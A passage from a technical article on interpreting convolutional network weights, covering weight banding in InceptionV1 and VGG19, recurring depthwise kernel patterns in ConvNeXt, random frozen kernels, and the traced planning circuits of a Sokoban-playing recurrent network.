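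Averaging along each row is a better-controlled version of the same experiment because it needs only 7 times as many parameters. It keeps the vertical position of each activation but loses the horizontal position. If bands exist only to preserve vertical information that the final average would discard, they should have disappeared from the network. Instead, 5a had bands much like those normally seen in 5b, which surprised Petrov and colleagues.

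The bands may not have "moved" to 5a, since the unmodified network usually had them there too. The result does show that the last layer stops forming bands when the next step preserves vertical position, as the hypothesis predicts. The bands in 5a are harder to explain. They might compensate for pooling elsewhere in the network, since the hypothesis covers pooling operations in general. But the hypothesis is difficult to refute if it can attribute bands in any layer to some pooling step.

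### VGG19 does not fit

Petrov and colleagues repeated the two main experiments on InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19, training each from scratch. Rotating the photographs turned the bands vertical in all three networks. Removing the final pooling eliminated the bands in InceptionV1 and ResNet50, but VGG19's filters looked much the same.

VGG19's design may explain why removing its final pooling step had little effect, though the article doesn't discuss this. In its published form, VGG19 has no global average pooling. It ends with max pooling over 2 × 2 windows, which still leaves a 7 × 7 grid for the fully connected layers, so removing that step changes the network much less than removing a global average would. But this makes the original bands in VGG19 more puzzling, because its fully connected layers could already treat the top and bottom of an image differently.

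The comparison with AlexNet also becomes less convincing. The published AlexNet has max pooling between its last convolutional layer and its first fully connected layer, as VGG19 does, although Petrov and colleagues describe the two layers as directly connected. The two networks therefore end in much the same way, yet only VGG19 has bands. One obvious difference is depth, with 16 convolutional layers in VGG19 and 5 in AlexNet.

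The experiments show that the direction of the bands depends on the orientation of the training images, and that changing how a network ends can remove bands from its last layer. Global average pooling encourages bands in at least three networks, but the results for VGG19 suggest that bands can form without it.

### Whether the bands preserve position

None of these experiments directly tests what the bands do. The rotation experiment shows that the data shape the bands, but a network may pick up a pattern from its data without depending on it. Petrov and colleagues therefore go too far when they say in a footnote that the experiment shows that banding encodes useful information.

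A more direct test would be to edit the bands in a trained network. A researcher could replace the weights in each column of a filter with their average, which would erase the differences between rows, and then check whether the network starts to confuse scenes that differ mainly in vertical layout. Averaging along the rows instead would be a useful comparison, because it should do little damage to a banded filter. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

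Later research makes the hypothesis more plausible in one respect, by showing that spatial information can survive global average pooling. In *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) placed a small photograph in one cell of an otherwise black grid and trained a network to identify the cell. Although the network ended with global average pooling, it was 100% accurate even on a 7 × 7 grid, because different channels could represent different cells. When the researchers randomly shuffled the channels after pooling, before a final layer that identified the cell, accuracy on the 7 × 7 grid fell to 21–24%, depending on how the network filled in values beyond the image's edge.

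That network had been trained to output positions, unlike ordinary classifiers. Islam and colleagues therefore took a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, froze its weights and trained only a small decoder to find the cell. The decoder recovered position from this network too, but as with any probe, this does not show that the classifier uses the information.

Islam and colleagues tested whether a network uses information about position by switching off channels in one that labels every pixel of a street scene. Switching off the 500 channels that seemed to carry the most information about position lowered its score on a standard measure of overlap with the correct labels from 74.0% to 64.7%, while switching off 500 random channels lowered it to 70.5%. But they had identified the position channels by flipping images from left to right, so the experiment concerns horizontal position, which banded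 filters largely ignore. It also measured where things are in the whole image, whereas a banded filter compares things above and below one another within its window. The results show that channels can carry information about position through an average, but they don't show that the bands put it there.

In *CNN Filter DB*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2022) report similarly suggestive evidence from 1.46 billion 3 × 3 kernel slices, taken from 647 trained networks. Slices from the last tenth of a network's depth differed most from those elsewhere. Gavrikov and Keuper also measured the variety of slices within each layer, on a scale from 0, where all slices are scaled copies of one pattern, to log₁₀ 9 ≈ 0.95, where nine independent patterns contribute equally. The average fell from 0.75 in early layers to 0.5 in late ones.

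A layer of perfectly horizontal bands could score at most log₁₀ 3 ≈ 0.48, because each slice would contain only three different numbers, one for each row. The fall is therefore consistent with widespread banding, but any other three patterns could give the same score. Gavrikov and Keuper also found that variety fell faster in networks that were larger than their task required, and this has no obvious connection to bands.

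Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, still called weight banding "a particularly interesting example of a larger-scale structure", but offered no new test or explanation.

### A finding without a recommendation

Petrov and colleagues were unsure whether the bands are good or bad for a network. If information about position could reach the output more efficiently, the last layers might be free to represent other relationships between features. But the researchers did not propose a better design and said they had no action to recommend.

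Zeiler and Fergus used pictures of filters to redesign AlexNet in 2013, and many people hoped that understanding networks would lead to better ones. Eight years later, Petrov and colleagues thought it unclear whether there had been any significant successes of this kind. They considered this a sign of serious limitations in their own work, but thought that results like a consistent link between a network's design and its trained weights might eventually help designers.

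## ConvNeXt: spatial filters that are readable at every depth

The horizontal bands in InceptionV1 became visible only after a program condensed hundreds of kernel slices into three colours. Some newer convolutional networks don't need this step, because each channel has only one kernel slice. ConvNeXt is the best studied of these. Zhuang Liu and colleagues introduced it in 2022 as a fully convolutional competitor to vision transformers.

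### One kernel per channel

An ordinary convolution has a separate kernel slice for every pair of input and output channels, so it looks for spatial patterns and mixes channels in a single sum. A depthwise-separable convolution does these two jobs one after the other. First, a depthwise convolution applies one kernel slice, K, to each channel i separately:

d(x, y, i) = Σ K(u, v, i) · a(x + u, y + v, i), summed over u and v

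Then a pointwise convolution mixes the channels at each position, ignoring neighbouring positions:

z(x, y, j) = Σ P(i, j) · d(x, y, i), summed over i

Substituting the first formula into the second gives P(i, j) · K(u, v, i) as the slice from input channel i to output channel j. The slices for input channel i therefore all have the same spatial pattern and differ only in strength and sign. In an ordinary convolution, the same input channel could have an arch-shaped slice for one output channel and a striped slice for another.

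This restriction saves many weights. In *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters from the "master key filters hypothesis"*, Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025) give the counts for k × k kernels with C input and C output channels: an ordinary convolution has k²C² weights, and a depthwise-separable one has k²C + C². For 7 × 7 kernels, the size ConvNeXt uses, these counts are 49C² and 49C + C².

| Channels | Weights, ordinary | Weights, depthwise-separable | Slices, ordinary | Slices, depthwise |
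|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 451,584 | 13,920 | 9,216 | 96 |
| 768 | 28,901,376 | 627,456 | 589,824 | 768 |

ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, a small model from the second version of the family, has three blocks with 96 channels, three with 192, nine with 384 and three with 768. Each block contains one depthwise convolution, for a total of 288 + 576 + 3,456 + 2,304 = 6,624 kernels. At five seconds each, a person could look at all of them in just over nine hours, compared with 45 hours for the single hidden layer of ordinary convolution considered earlier.

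However, these kernels hold only 6,624 × 49 = 324,576 weights, or about 1% of the network's 28 million. Most of the rest are pointwise weights, each a single number with no spatial pattern to draw. The network also uses a few ordinary convolutions to shrink the grid at its entrance and between its four stages.

### Sorting over a million kernels

In *Unveiling the Unseen*, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024) began by looking at randomly chosen kernels from many trained networks. They saw no structure in the kernels of VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, which use ordinary convolutions. In networks with depthwise convolutions, they saw the same few patterns repeatedly, even in the last layers.

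They then collected more than a million depthwise kernels of size 7 × 7 and more than a million of size 5 × 5, and sorted each set by the same procedure:

1. Subtract each kernel's average weight and rescale the kernel to a standard length, so that only its pattern matters.
2. Train an autoencoder to compress each kernel into a single number between 0 and 1 and to rebuild the kernel from that number.
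3. Put evenly spaced numbers through the rebuilding half to produce a spectrum of patterns, and label stretches of the spectrum by hand.
4. Compare each real kernel with 10,000 patterns from the spectrum, and assign it to the closest one if the match is good enough.

A longer code would have allowed more accurate reconstructions, but a single number made the spectrum easy to display and label.

Most of the labelled patterns resemble a difference of Gaussians or one of its derivatives. A Gaussian is a bell-shaped bump, and subtracting a wide bump from a narrow one leaves a positive centre with a negative surround. A simplified row of such a kernel might be −1, −1, 4, −1, −1. It gives 0 on uniform activations of 5 and 12 on activations of 5, 5, 8, 5, 5, so it picks out places where a channel is stronger than in the surrounding area. Babaiee and colleagues call this pattern "on-centre" and its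 negative "off-centre". The first derivative compares two sides of the window, much as the hand-made edge filter does. Neuroscientists have long used the same functions to model cells in mammals' visual systems. Another common pattern is a cross, for which the researchers had no exact formula. In ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, on-centre and off-centre kernels dominate the early layers, and cross-shaped kernels dominate the last layer.

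The share of kernels that matched the spectrum varied widely between networks.

| Network (7 × 7 kernels, trained on standard ImageNet) | Share matched |
|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | 97% |
| ConvNeXt Tiny | 95% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Huge | 82% |
| HorNet Tiny | 81% |
| MogaNet Small | 79% |
| ConvMixer (32 layers) | 57% |

These shares depend on the threshold in the fourth step. For 7 × 7 kernels, Babaiee and colleagues accepted a cosine dissimilarity below 0.3. Because they had already subtracted the averages, this means a correlation above 0.7 between the kernel's 49 weights and the pattern's. A kernel could qualify even if the pattern accounted for only about half of the variation in its weights (0.7² = 0.49). Such a match is still very unlikely to arise by chance, because a random 7 × 7 kernel's correlation with a fixed pattern is typically only about 0.14 in size. The 97% therefore means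 that nearly all the kernels clearly resemble something on the spectrum, though many may match loosely. It also includes a small fraction that matched unlabelled stretches of the spectrum. For 5 × 5 kernels, which tend to resemble patterns more closely by chance, the threshold was a stricter 0.2.

The researchers suspected that many of ConvMixer's kernels were noisy versions of the same patterns and had narrowly missed the threshold. They initialised another ConvMixer with difference-of-Gaussians kernels and trained it for 50 passes through the data. It reached 69.0% accuracy, compared with 66.4% from random initialisation, and 96% of its kernels met the threshold. The 96% figure is weak evidence of what training produces, since the kernels seem to have barely changed from their starting patterns. The better accuracy is mild evidence that the patterns suit the network, though it comes from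 a single run.

In *Unveiling the Unseen*, the more accurate networks within a family often had a smaller share of kernels that fitted the spectrum, although the paper says that more accurate networks generally had more such kernels. ConvNeXt V2 Huge is more accurate than V2 Tiny (86.3% against 83.0%), but a smaller share of its kernels fitted. In HorNet, the share falls from 81% in the smallest model to 69% in the largest.

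A depthwise design does not guarantee readable kernels. Layer 14 of HorNet Tiny has almost none of the familiar patterns, although the layers on either side do, and the researchers could not explain why. When they trained ConvMixer on only ten ImageNet classes, or on the small images of CIFAR-10, its kernels showed no clear patterns. Training on a large and varied set of photographs also seems to be necessary.

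### Moving kernels from one network to another

If the same patterns recur in every layer and every network, kernels from one network should work in another. Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues propose in *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* (2025) that certain sets of kernels, which they call "master key filters", suit all kinds of images. They also propose that training moves depthwise kernels towards these sets, whatever the dataset, task or architecture.

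The proposal challenges a common interpretation of a 2014 experiment by Jason Yosinski and colleagues. They trained a network on ImageNet's man-made objects, copied its first few layers into a new network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on natural things. The more layers they copied, the worse the new network did, which many researchers took as evidence that deep filters specialise in particular classes.

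Babaiee and colleagues repeated the experiment with ConvNeXt Tiny, but copied only the depthwise kernels and trained everything else from random initialization.

| Depthwise kernels in the new network | Accuracy on natural things |
|---|---|
| Learned from natural things | 86.9% |
| Copied from the man-made network and frozen | 86.9% |
| Copied, then shuffled at random across layers | 86.2% |
| Copied from the first three layers only, and repeated through the rest | 86.9% |

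Even with the shuffled kernels, accuracy fell by only 0.7 percentage points, so a kernel evidently doesn't need to be in the layer where it developed. However, the new network had a full training run to adapt to them, and the result would presumably have been very different without that training.

Experiments on smaller datasets show that some kernels are better than others. The researchers trained ConvNeXt Femto, an even smaller model, on about 4,000 photographs of cats and dogs. It reached 52.4% accuracy with frozen kernels that an earlier network had learned from the same photographs, and 61.9% with kernels learned from 75,000 photographs of food. Kernels learned from the pet photographs lowered accuracy on food from 87.3% to 78.2%. Kernels from larger datasets usually did better, even when the subject matter was very different, so the quantity and variety of the photographs seem to matter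 more than what they show.

### Eight patterns for a whole network

Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, looked for the smallest set of patterns that would do. They took 50 evenly spaced patterns from an autoencoder's spectrum and replaced every kernel in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny with its best approximation of the form

a · f + b

where f is one of the patterns, and a and b are numbers chosen separately for each kernel. They then discarded patterns one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal did the least damage to accuracy. Accuracy held fairly steady until about eight patterns remained. A second search, among close variants of the ten best, produced the final eight.

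The table gives ImageNet accuracy after such replacements, with no further training.

| Patterns available | ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | ConvNeXt V2 Huge | HorNet Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original kernels | 83.0% | 86.3% | 82.3% |
| 50 evenly spaced | 75.4% | 84.0% | 79.4% |
| 10 evenly spaced | 1.0% | 2.0% | 66.3% |
| 8 from the search | 76.7% | 82.8% | 76.0% |
| 8 random | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

Losing only 3.5 points is remarkable for V2 Huge, which has 49,632 kernels. The HorNet result is good evidence that the patterns are not specific to ConvNeXt, since the search never used HorNet. But describing the modified networks as having eight kernels slightly overstates the simplification, because each kernel keeps its own a and b. Adding b to all 49 weights blends in a plain average of the whole window. The loss of 6.3 points in V2 Tiny also shows that the details lost in the approximation contributed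 to the trained network's performance.

Babaiee and colleagues next trained networks whose kernels were frozen copies of the eight patterns, with a learnable bias. They left out the scale factor a because the pointwise weights that follow can largely absorb it, as with the earlier rescaling by c. V2 Tiny reached 82.7% accuracy, compared with 82.5% after ordinary training alone and 82.9% when ordinary training followed a compute-intensive extra stage. V2 Pico, a smaller model, reached 80.2%, and HorNet Tiny reached 81.8%, half a percentage point below its usual accuracy.

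The eight patterns helped most when training data were scarce. On the pet photographs, ConvNeXt Femto scored 36.3% after ordinary training, 56.0% with frozen kernels from ImageNet and 66.4% with the eight patterns. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, the eight patterns gave 96.3%, slightly below the 96.9% from ordinary training.

### Formulas in place of learned kernels

Lindeberg and colleagues replaced the eight learned patterns with formulas from scale-space theory, which describes how an image changes as it is blurred. Given a few general requirements, such as treating all directions alike, the theory derives Gaussians and their derivatives as the natural first filters for a vision system.

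Write T(m, n) for a slight Gaussian blur, where m and n count cells across and up from the centre of the kernel. The eight idealised kernels are:

- four differences between adjacent cells of the blur, such as T(m + 1, n) − T(m, n), one for each of the four directions
- two differences between cells on opposite sides, (T(m + 1, n) − T(m − 1, n))/2 and its vertical counterpart
- one sharpening kernel, which keeps the original activation and exaggerates its difference from its surroundings
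- the blur T itself

The learned patterns roughly follow these formulas. For example, one has a weight of −0.46 in the central cell and 0.85 in the cell to its right, whereas an exact difference would have equal and opposite weights.

Lindeberg and colleagues tried six ways of choosing the amount of blur and tested the results in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny. Without further training, the best set of kernels gave 65.7% accuracy and the worst 61.0%. When they froze the best set and trained the rest of the network, accuracy averaged 82.5% over three runs, compared with 82.8% for a network with ordinary learned kernels. Letting training adjust the amount of blur raised accuracy only to 82.6%.

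The 65.7% result, obtained without further training, measures how well the formulas describe the kernels that this network learned. It is 17 points below 83.0%, so the formulas miss a good deal, and Lindeberg and colleagues' conclusion that idealised filters approximate the learned ones very well is too strong. The 82.5% result shows that a network can work well with such kernels, much as the hand-made curve detector showed that a simple recipe was enough to produce similar responses.

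The frozen network also benefited from earlier training. Lindeberg and colleagues gave each position whichever of the eight formulas best matched the kernel there in a fully trained network, and the other weights came from pretraining. Of the 6,624 kernels, 4,176 (63%) were closest to the blur. With the amount of blur they chose, about half of the kernel's total weight is in the central cell. So most of the network's spatial filtering passes on a channel, perhaps with its sign reversed, after mixing in some of the nearby values.

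This may partly explain why shuffling did so little harm to ConvNeXt Tiny. If its mix of kernel types is similar, a random shuffle would leave a kernel of the same type in about 43% of positions.

### Where the network distinguishes one class from another

An on-centre kernel is easy to describe, but it explains little unless we know what its channel responds to. The same is true of the edge-shaped slice discussed at the beginning.

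Suppose one channel detects fur, another detects metal, and both have the same on-centre kernel. At some position, the depthwise convolution gives 4 for fur and 1 for metal.

| Unit | Pointwise weight from fur | Pointwise weight from metal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| Car | −1 | 1 | −3 |

If we exchange the two rows of weights, the network calls this cat a car. Every picture of its kernels stays exactly the same.

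Even if real networks have cat-like kernels in cat channels, this probably doesn't matter much, because in the transfer tests, kernels from a network trained only on man-made objects worked just as well for natural things. Most of what separates one class from another must therefore be in the weights that the researchers retrained, the great majority of which are pointwise.

Babaiee and colleagues tried to test this directly by freezing and transferring the pointwise weights instead. Accuracy fell even when the weights came from a network trained on the same dataset, dropping from 87.6% to 63.6% on the food photographs. Those weights had already worked well on the same task, so over-specialisation can't explain the fall. It probably reflects a difficulty in training new kernels around frozen pointwise weights. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether pointwise weights are specific to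 particular classes.

Ordinary convolutions provide better evidence. In *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, Guth and Ménard (2024) trained versions of VGG-11 and computed, for each layer, the few spatial patterns that best account for the variation among its kernel slices. From the second layer on, these patterns were much the same at every depth, for three kernel sizes and three datasets. Training on randomly assigned ImageNet labels barely changed them. Random labels give a network no real classes to learn, so patterns that still appear cannot be what distinguishes one real class from another.

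Guth and Ménard then froze the first five patterns and their negatives and trained only the weights that mix channels, which recovered most of the network's accuracy. The same channel can represent different things in two networks, so they aligned the channels by their activations before comparing the mixing weights. The similarity between weights learned from true labels and from random labels was only about 0.2, on a scale where 0 means no more alike than chance and 1 means as alike as sampling noise allows. For networks trained on different sets of photographs, the mixing weights were similar in the earlier layers and diverged in the deeper ones. This is what we would expect if the class-specific computation happens in the channel mixing. They note that the main directions in these weights are hard to visualise and interpret.

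### Networks with random kernels

If mixing matters so much, the kernels may not need to be learned. In *The Power of Linear Combinations*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2023) froze every spatial kernel at its random starting values and trained everything else. This lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet by 35.3 points. Six other networks, which have pointwise convolutions after their spatial ones, lost only 3.2 to 8.2 points.

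The reason is that mixing the outputs of two kernels can amount to applying a new kernel. If K₁ and K₂ both act on the same channel X, and * stands for convolution, then

p₁ · (K₁ * X) + p₂ · (K₂ * X) = (p₁K₁ + p₂K₂) * X

Nine random 3 × 3 kernels are almost always enough to build any 3 × 3 kernel this way. To test this explanation, Gavrikov and Keuper added a pointwise convolution directly after each spatial convolution in a variant of ResNet-18, and increased the number of random kernels available for mixing.

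| Kernels available for mixing | Random and frozen | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| No mixing added | 37.9% | 72.6% |
| Same number as before | 61.3% | 71.8% |
| 8 times as many | 71.3% | 71.9% |
| 64 times as many | 72.5% | 71.9% |

Random kernels did as well as learned ones given enough mixing. Each ImageNet result comes from one run, but repeated runs on CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern.

The explanation fits ConvNeXt less well. As Lindeberg and colleagues point out, depthwise kernels act on different channels, so a pointwise convolution does not combine the kernels themselves. It can approximate this only if several channels carry similar content. That may often be the case, since MobileNet, which also uses depthwise convolutions, was among the networks that lost little.

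These results support the view that most of the important learning happens in the mixing. They also weaken the case that the eight patterns are special, because a network that reaches 82.7% with them might do nearly as well with other frozen kernels. The 0.1% for eight random patterns doesn't settle this, since Babaiee and colleagues put them into an already trained network without retraining it. The missing comparison is a ConvNeXt trained from the start with eight random frozen kernels.

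There are reasons to expect it to do worse. Gavrikov and Keuper found that the disadvantage of random kernels grew with kernel size, although more mixing still closed the gap. Large learned kernels vary mostly near the centre, while random kernels and their mixtures vary equally everywhere. ConvNeXt's 7 × 7 kernels are large enough for this to matter. The choice of frozen kernels can also make a big difference when there is little data to learn the mixing from, as the results on the pet photographs show.

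### Whether ordinary kernels lack structure

Babaiee and colleagues saw no structure in ordinary kernels, while Olah's group found arches in InceptionV1, because the two groups looked at different samples. A random slice from an ordinary layer usually connects two largely unrelated channels, and its weights may be small. Olah's group labelled the channels first, then displayed the slices with large weights between related detectors.

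Kernel size may also have exaggerated the contrast. VGG, ResNet and DenseNet mostly use 3 × 3 kernels, which have only nine weights to form a pattern. Babaiee and colleagues' autoencoder worked poorly on depthwise kernels of that size, so they needed another method to find the familiar patterns. Guth and Ménard gave an ordinary VGG network 7 × 7 kernels and described the individual slices as rather smooth and redundant. The small set of patterns underlying them became apparent only in the statistics.

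Ordinary kernels have structure, but seeing it requires labels or statistics. Depthwise kernels are readable without either, partly because they contain less information. In InceptionV1, an arch-shaped kernel slice between two labelled curve detectors shows how the network assembles a long curve from short ones. To learn as much from ConvNeXt, a researcher would have to label its channels and then read the pointwise weights between them, which involves the same difficulties as in InceptionV1. There is little sign that the labelling would be easier, since people in the 2023 comparison of nine networks predicted the responses of a ConvNeXt's units no better than those of InceptionV1's.

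## A Sokoban-playing network whose plans can be traced

Researchers have made more progress than with ConvNeXt in interpreting a much smaller convolutional network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. They labelled most of the network's channels, then examined the kernels connecting them. Many of the channels map where the boxes will go, so one can see a plan develop before the first push.

In Sokoban, an agent walks on a grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. It can't pull a box or push two at once, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *SokoBench* (2026), which uses the game to test large language models, notes that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete. Roughly, this means solving levels of any size is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory.

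### Three layers, three passes per move

Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the network's design, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), in *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019). They gave it convolutions and a memory but no planning method, and relied on training to produce one. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI trained their own copy for *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024). It learned by trial and error on 900,000 levels. The reward was 10 for solving a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target and −1 for pushing a box off one, with a penalty of 0.1 for every step.

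The input is an image of 10 × 10 pixels, one per square, whose colours distinguish walls, floor, boxes, targets and the agent. An encoder converts the image into 32 channels, which feed three further layers that each have 32 channels on the same grid. The network runs through these three layers three times before every move, which is why it is called DRC(3,3). A final module, which is not convolutional, then chooses up, down, left or right. According to the conference slides *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, the network has 1.28 million parameters, about 1% as many as the early language model GPT-2 small.

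Each of the three layers computes its activations h as

h = o · tanh(f · c + i · j)

where c is a value stored from the previous pass and i, j, f and o are "gates". A gate adds up convolutions of the encoder's output, of another layer's activations and of its own layer's earlier activations. It then squeezes the sum into the range −1 to 1 (for i and o) or 0 to 1 (for j and f). Because the gates multiply one another, a positive weight does not always raise h. If tanh(f · c + i · j) is negative, for example, raising o makes h more negative.

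The network solves 76.6% of medium-difficulty levels, or 81.3% if it first receives the opening image for six extra steps without moving. Without the extra steps, the agent often walks in a circle before touching a box. When the 2024 researchers made it wait for six steps first, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared, which suggests that the circling gives the network time to compute. The rest of the research investigates what the network computes in that time.

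### Probes that predict future pushes

Bush, Chung and colleagues used probes to look for a plan in a DRC(3,3) they had trained separately (*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). For each square, one probe took a layer's 32 activations there and predicted whether a box would ever leave the square and, if so, in which direction the next box to leave would go. A second probe made similar predictions about the agent's movements.

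The probes did far better than similar probes trained on the input image, so they were probably detecting something the network had computed. Adding the activations of the eight neighbouring squares to their input barely helped, so the plan for a square is stored at that square.

Bush and colleagues drew the predictions for a whole level as arrows. The arrows formed connected routes, several of which grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When one route turned out to be blocked, another replaced it.

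The researchers also tested whether the agent depended on these activations. They built 200 levels in which a box could reach a target by a short route or a long one. They then added the probe's weights to the activations to mark the short route as unused and the first push of the long route as planned. Doing this in the last layer made the agent push the box the long way in 80.6% of attempts, compared with 4.1% for random changes of similar size. So the activations the probe found influence the agent, at least in levels built to offer a simple choice.

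### Reading the plan from single channels

A probe combines many channels, so its success doesn't show which of them the network uses. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) therefore returned to FAR.AI's network and inspected all 96 channels by hand in *Interpreting learned search*. A revised version appeared at a 2026 conference as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

| Channels | Number | What a strong activation at a square means |
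|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | A box will later leave this square in the channel's direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | The agent will later leave this square in the channel's direction |
| Combined path | 29 | A mixture of several directions |
| Next action | 8 | The agent's next move |
| Entity | 8 | Usually a target, sometimes a box or the agent |
| Unlabelled | 21 | Unknown |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. If the box-right channels are strongly active at one square and the box-down channels at the square to its right, the network plans to push a box right and then down.

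The maps need correction before they are this easy to read. Many are shifted by a square or two, so the activation for a push from one square appears at a nearby square. Some channels also mark a planned push with a negative value. Taufeeque and colleagues estimated each shift by predicting the channel's activations from the level's layout and the agent's later moves. For the box-movement channels, the predictions had an average correlation of 66% with the real activations. Without the later moves, the average was 21%, so the channels don't just copy the level's layout.

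Boxes can cross the same square at different times and in different directions. The network handles this with short-term channels for roughly the next 10 steps and long-term channels for about 10 to 50 steps ahead. Suppose one box will leave a square to the right and another will later leave it downwards. A long-term channel stores the downward push while the short-term box-right channel suppresses the short-term box-down channel. Once the first box has gone, the suppression ends and the downward push appears in the short-term box-down channel.

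### Nine squares seen through one filter

The first step in explaining how a plan gets into the labelled channels is to find out how the image affects them. This is unusually simple in this network because the encoder is two convolutions with no non-linear step between them, and the next convolution, in each gate, also acts before any non-linear step. All three can therefore be multiplied together without the approximation that makes expanded weights in InceptionV1 risky.

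Two filters in one dimension show why. Let the first compute p(x) = a(x) + 2a(x + 1), and the second q(x) = p(x + 1) − p(x). Substituting the first into the second gives

q(x) = a(x + 1) + 2a(x + 2) − a(x) − 2a(x + 1) = −a(x) − a(x + 1) + 2a(x + 2)

This is a single filter of width 3, with weights −1, −1 and 2, and it gives the same result as applying the two filters of width 2 in turn, whatever the input. In the same way, the encoder's two 4 × 4 filters combine into a 7 × 7 filter (4 + 4 − 1 = 7), and combining that with the gate's 3 × 3 filter gives a 9 × 9 one. The combined filter is exact except for effects at the edge of the grid. It describes only what the image adds to a gate's sum, since the other convolutions also add to the sum before the gate applies its nonlinear function.

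Multiplying the layers also avoids labelling the encoder's internal channels. Labelling them would be pointless, because one could replace two channels with their sum and difference, adjust the next layer's weights to match, and leave the network's behaviour unchanged.

The combined filters have red, green and blue inputs, so they can be drawn in colour like AlexNet's first layer, but here the colours have exact meanings. Many filters detect the agent or a target, and some detect one a few squares away in a particular direction. Their output starts short pieces of path at the boxes, targets and agent.

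### Lengthening and turning a path

The kernels between path channels then extend these pieces. An idealised kernel from a box-right channel to itself looks like this:

| | left | middle | right |
|---|---|---|---|
| top | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| centre | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A kernel with a single 1, on the left, gives each square the activation of the square to its left. A box pushed right from that neighbouring square arrives at the current one, so the kernel extends the plan by one more push to the right. If the 1 is on the right instead, the kernel extends the path backwards by adding the push that would bring a box to the start of the path.

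Turning a planned path requires a kernel that connects channels for different directions. For example, a kernel from box-down to box-right with its weight at the top centre extends the path of a box arriving from above with a push to the right. Turning kernels have much smaller weights than straight ones, so paths tend to continue straight where possible.

These patterns appear clearly only in averages. Taufeeque and colleagues averaged the kernels between channels with the same labels, after correcting for the shifts. When they plotted the box-down kernels individually, many had the expected pattern but most did not. Someone who looked at a few kernels without labels would probably have missed the pattern.

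In a simplified example, a box is in the top left corner of a three-by-three grid, its target is in the bottom right corner and the centre is a wall. The agent has enough floor around the grid to get behind the box, but we ignore routes that take the box outside the grid. An arrow shows the direction in which a box would leave that square, and a dash means no push is planned there.

| | Start | After one extension | After competition |
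|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | ↓→, –, – | ↓→, →, ↓ | ↓, –, – |
| Middle row | –, wall, ↓ | ↓, wall, ↓ | ↓, wall, – |
| Bottom row | –, →, target | →, →, target | →, →, target |

The encoder first marks two possible pushes at the box and two that would end on the target. One extension forwards from the box adds a downward push in the middle row and a push to the right in the top row. One extension backwards from the target fills in the two remaining corners. This completes both routes without a search over the full distance from either end.

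### Competing routes and dead ends

The box can't leave in two directions at once, so the network has to discard a route. The short-term channels do this by reinforcing themselves and suppressing other directions at the same square. Suppose each direction's new value is twice its old value minus the other direction's old value. If down starts at 1.0 and right at 0.9, the values change to 1.1 and 0.8, then 1.4 and 0.5, then 2.3 and −0.4, so the gap triples on each pass. The real network limits the values, so the larger value doesn't keep growing.

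Taufeeque and colleagues built a level much like the nine-square example, with two equally good routes. The network took the route that goes down first, apparently because the box-down channels reinforce themselves more strongly than the box-right ones. When they set the weights between the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active. This is good evidence for the competition, because the edit removed the effect that the weights should produce.

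Negative values remove dead-end routes. For example, a plan might push a box to the right from three squares in a row, each with an activation of 1, with a wall fixed at −2 just after the third square. On each pass, a backward kernel adds the value of the square on the right to each square's value, and we keep the result between −1 and 1.

| Pass | First square | Second square | Third square | Wall |
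|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 5 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The same kernel would have built a path backwards from a target if the last value had been positive. Because the extension kernels propagate negative values as well as positive ones, the network doesn't need a separate mechanism for backtracking.

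In one 20 × 20 level, the network's backward search from the target ran into a wall, and negative values then travelled along the path to the last junction, where another branch took over. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the values at the wall positive, the network planned a route straight through it. They repeated this edit wherever a planned push had weakened sharply next to a negative value. The edit prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones. They suggest negative values in short-term channels also have other uses, such as settling the competition between directions. That is plausible, but about half of the short-term cases still have no tested explanation.

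FAR.AI's research on planning began with an even simpler network that solves mazes. According to *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, the network fills dead ends from their tips back to the junctions, which resembles the pruning step without the other steps.

### From the plan to the next move

The agent has to stand above a box to push it down, so a kernel from a box-down channel to an agent-down channel copies the planned push one square up. Other agent-movement channels extend the agent's path to the box, using kernels much like those for boxes.

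Four next-action channels, one per direction, then pick out the planned move at the agent's current square. Four more channels spread that move over the whole grid, where the final module reads it. After the move, the encoder detects the agent and any box in their new positions and cancels the part of the plan the agent has just carried out.

One could therefore trace a decision such as "down" from the final module back to the agent's square, then to a planned push, and then along the path to a box and a target. This is close to the traceability that Lipton's decomposability requires, but it applies only to the labelled part of the network.

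### Removing the memory of the plan

To test whether the path channels hold the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the channels' memory. At each step, they replaced the activations of a group of channels with those the network would have computed from the previous image alone, starting from a blank state. The channels could still respond to the current position, but they lost anything they had built up over earlier steps.

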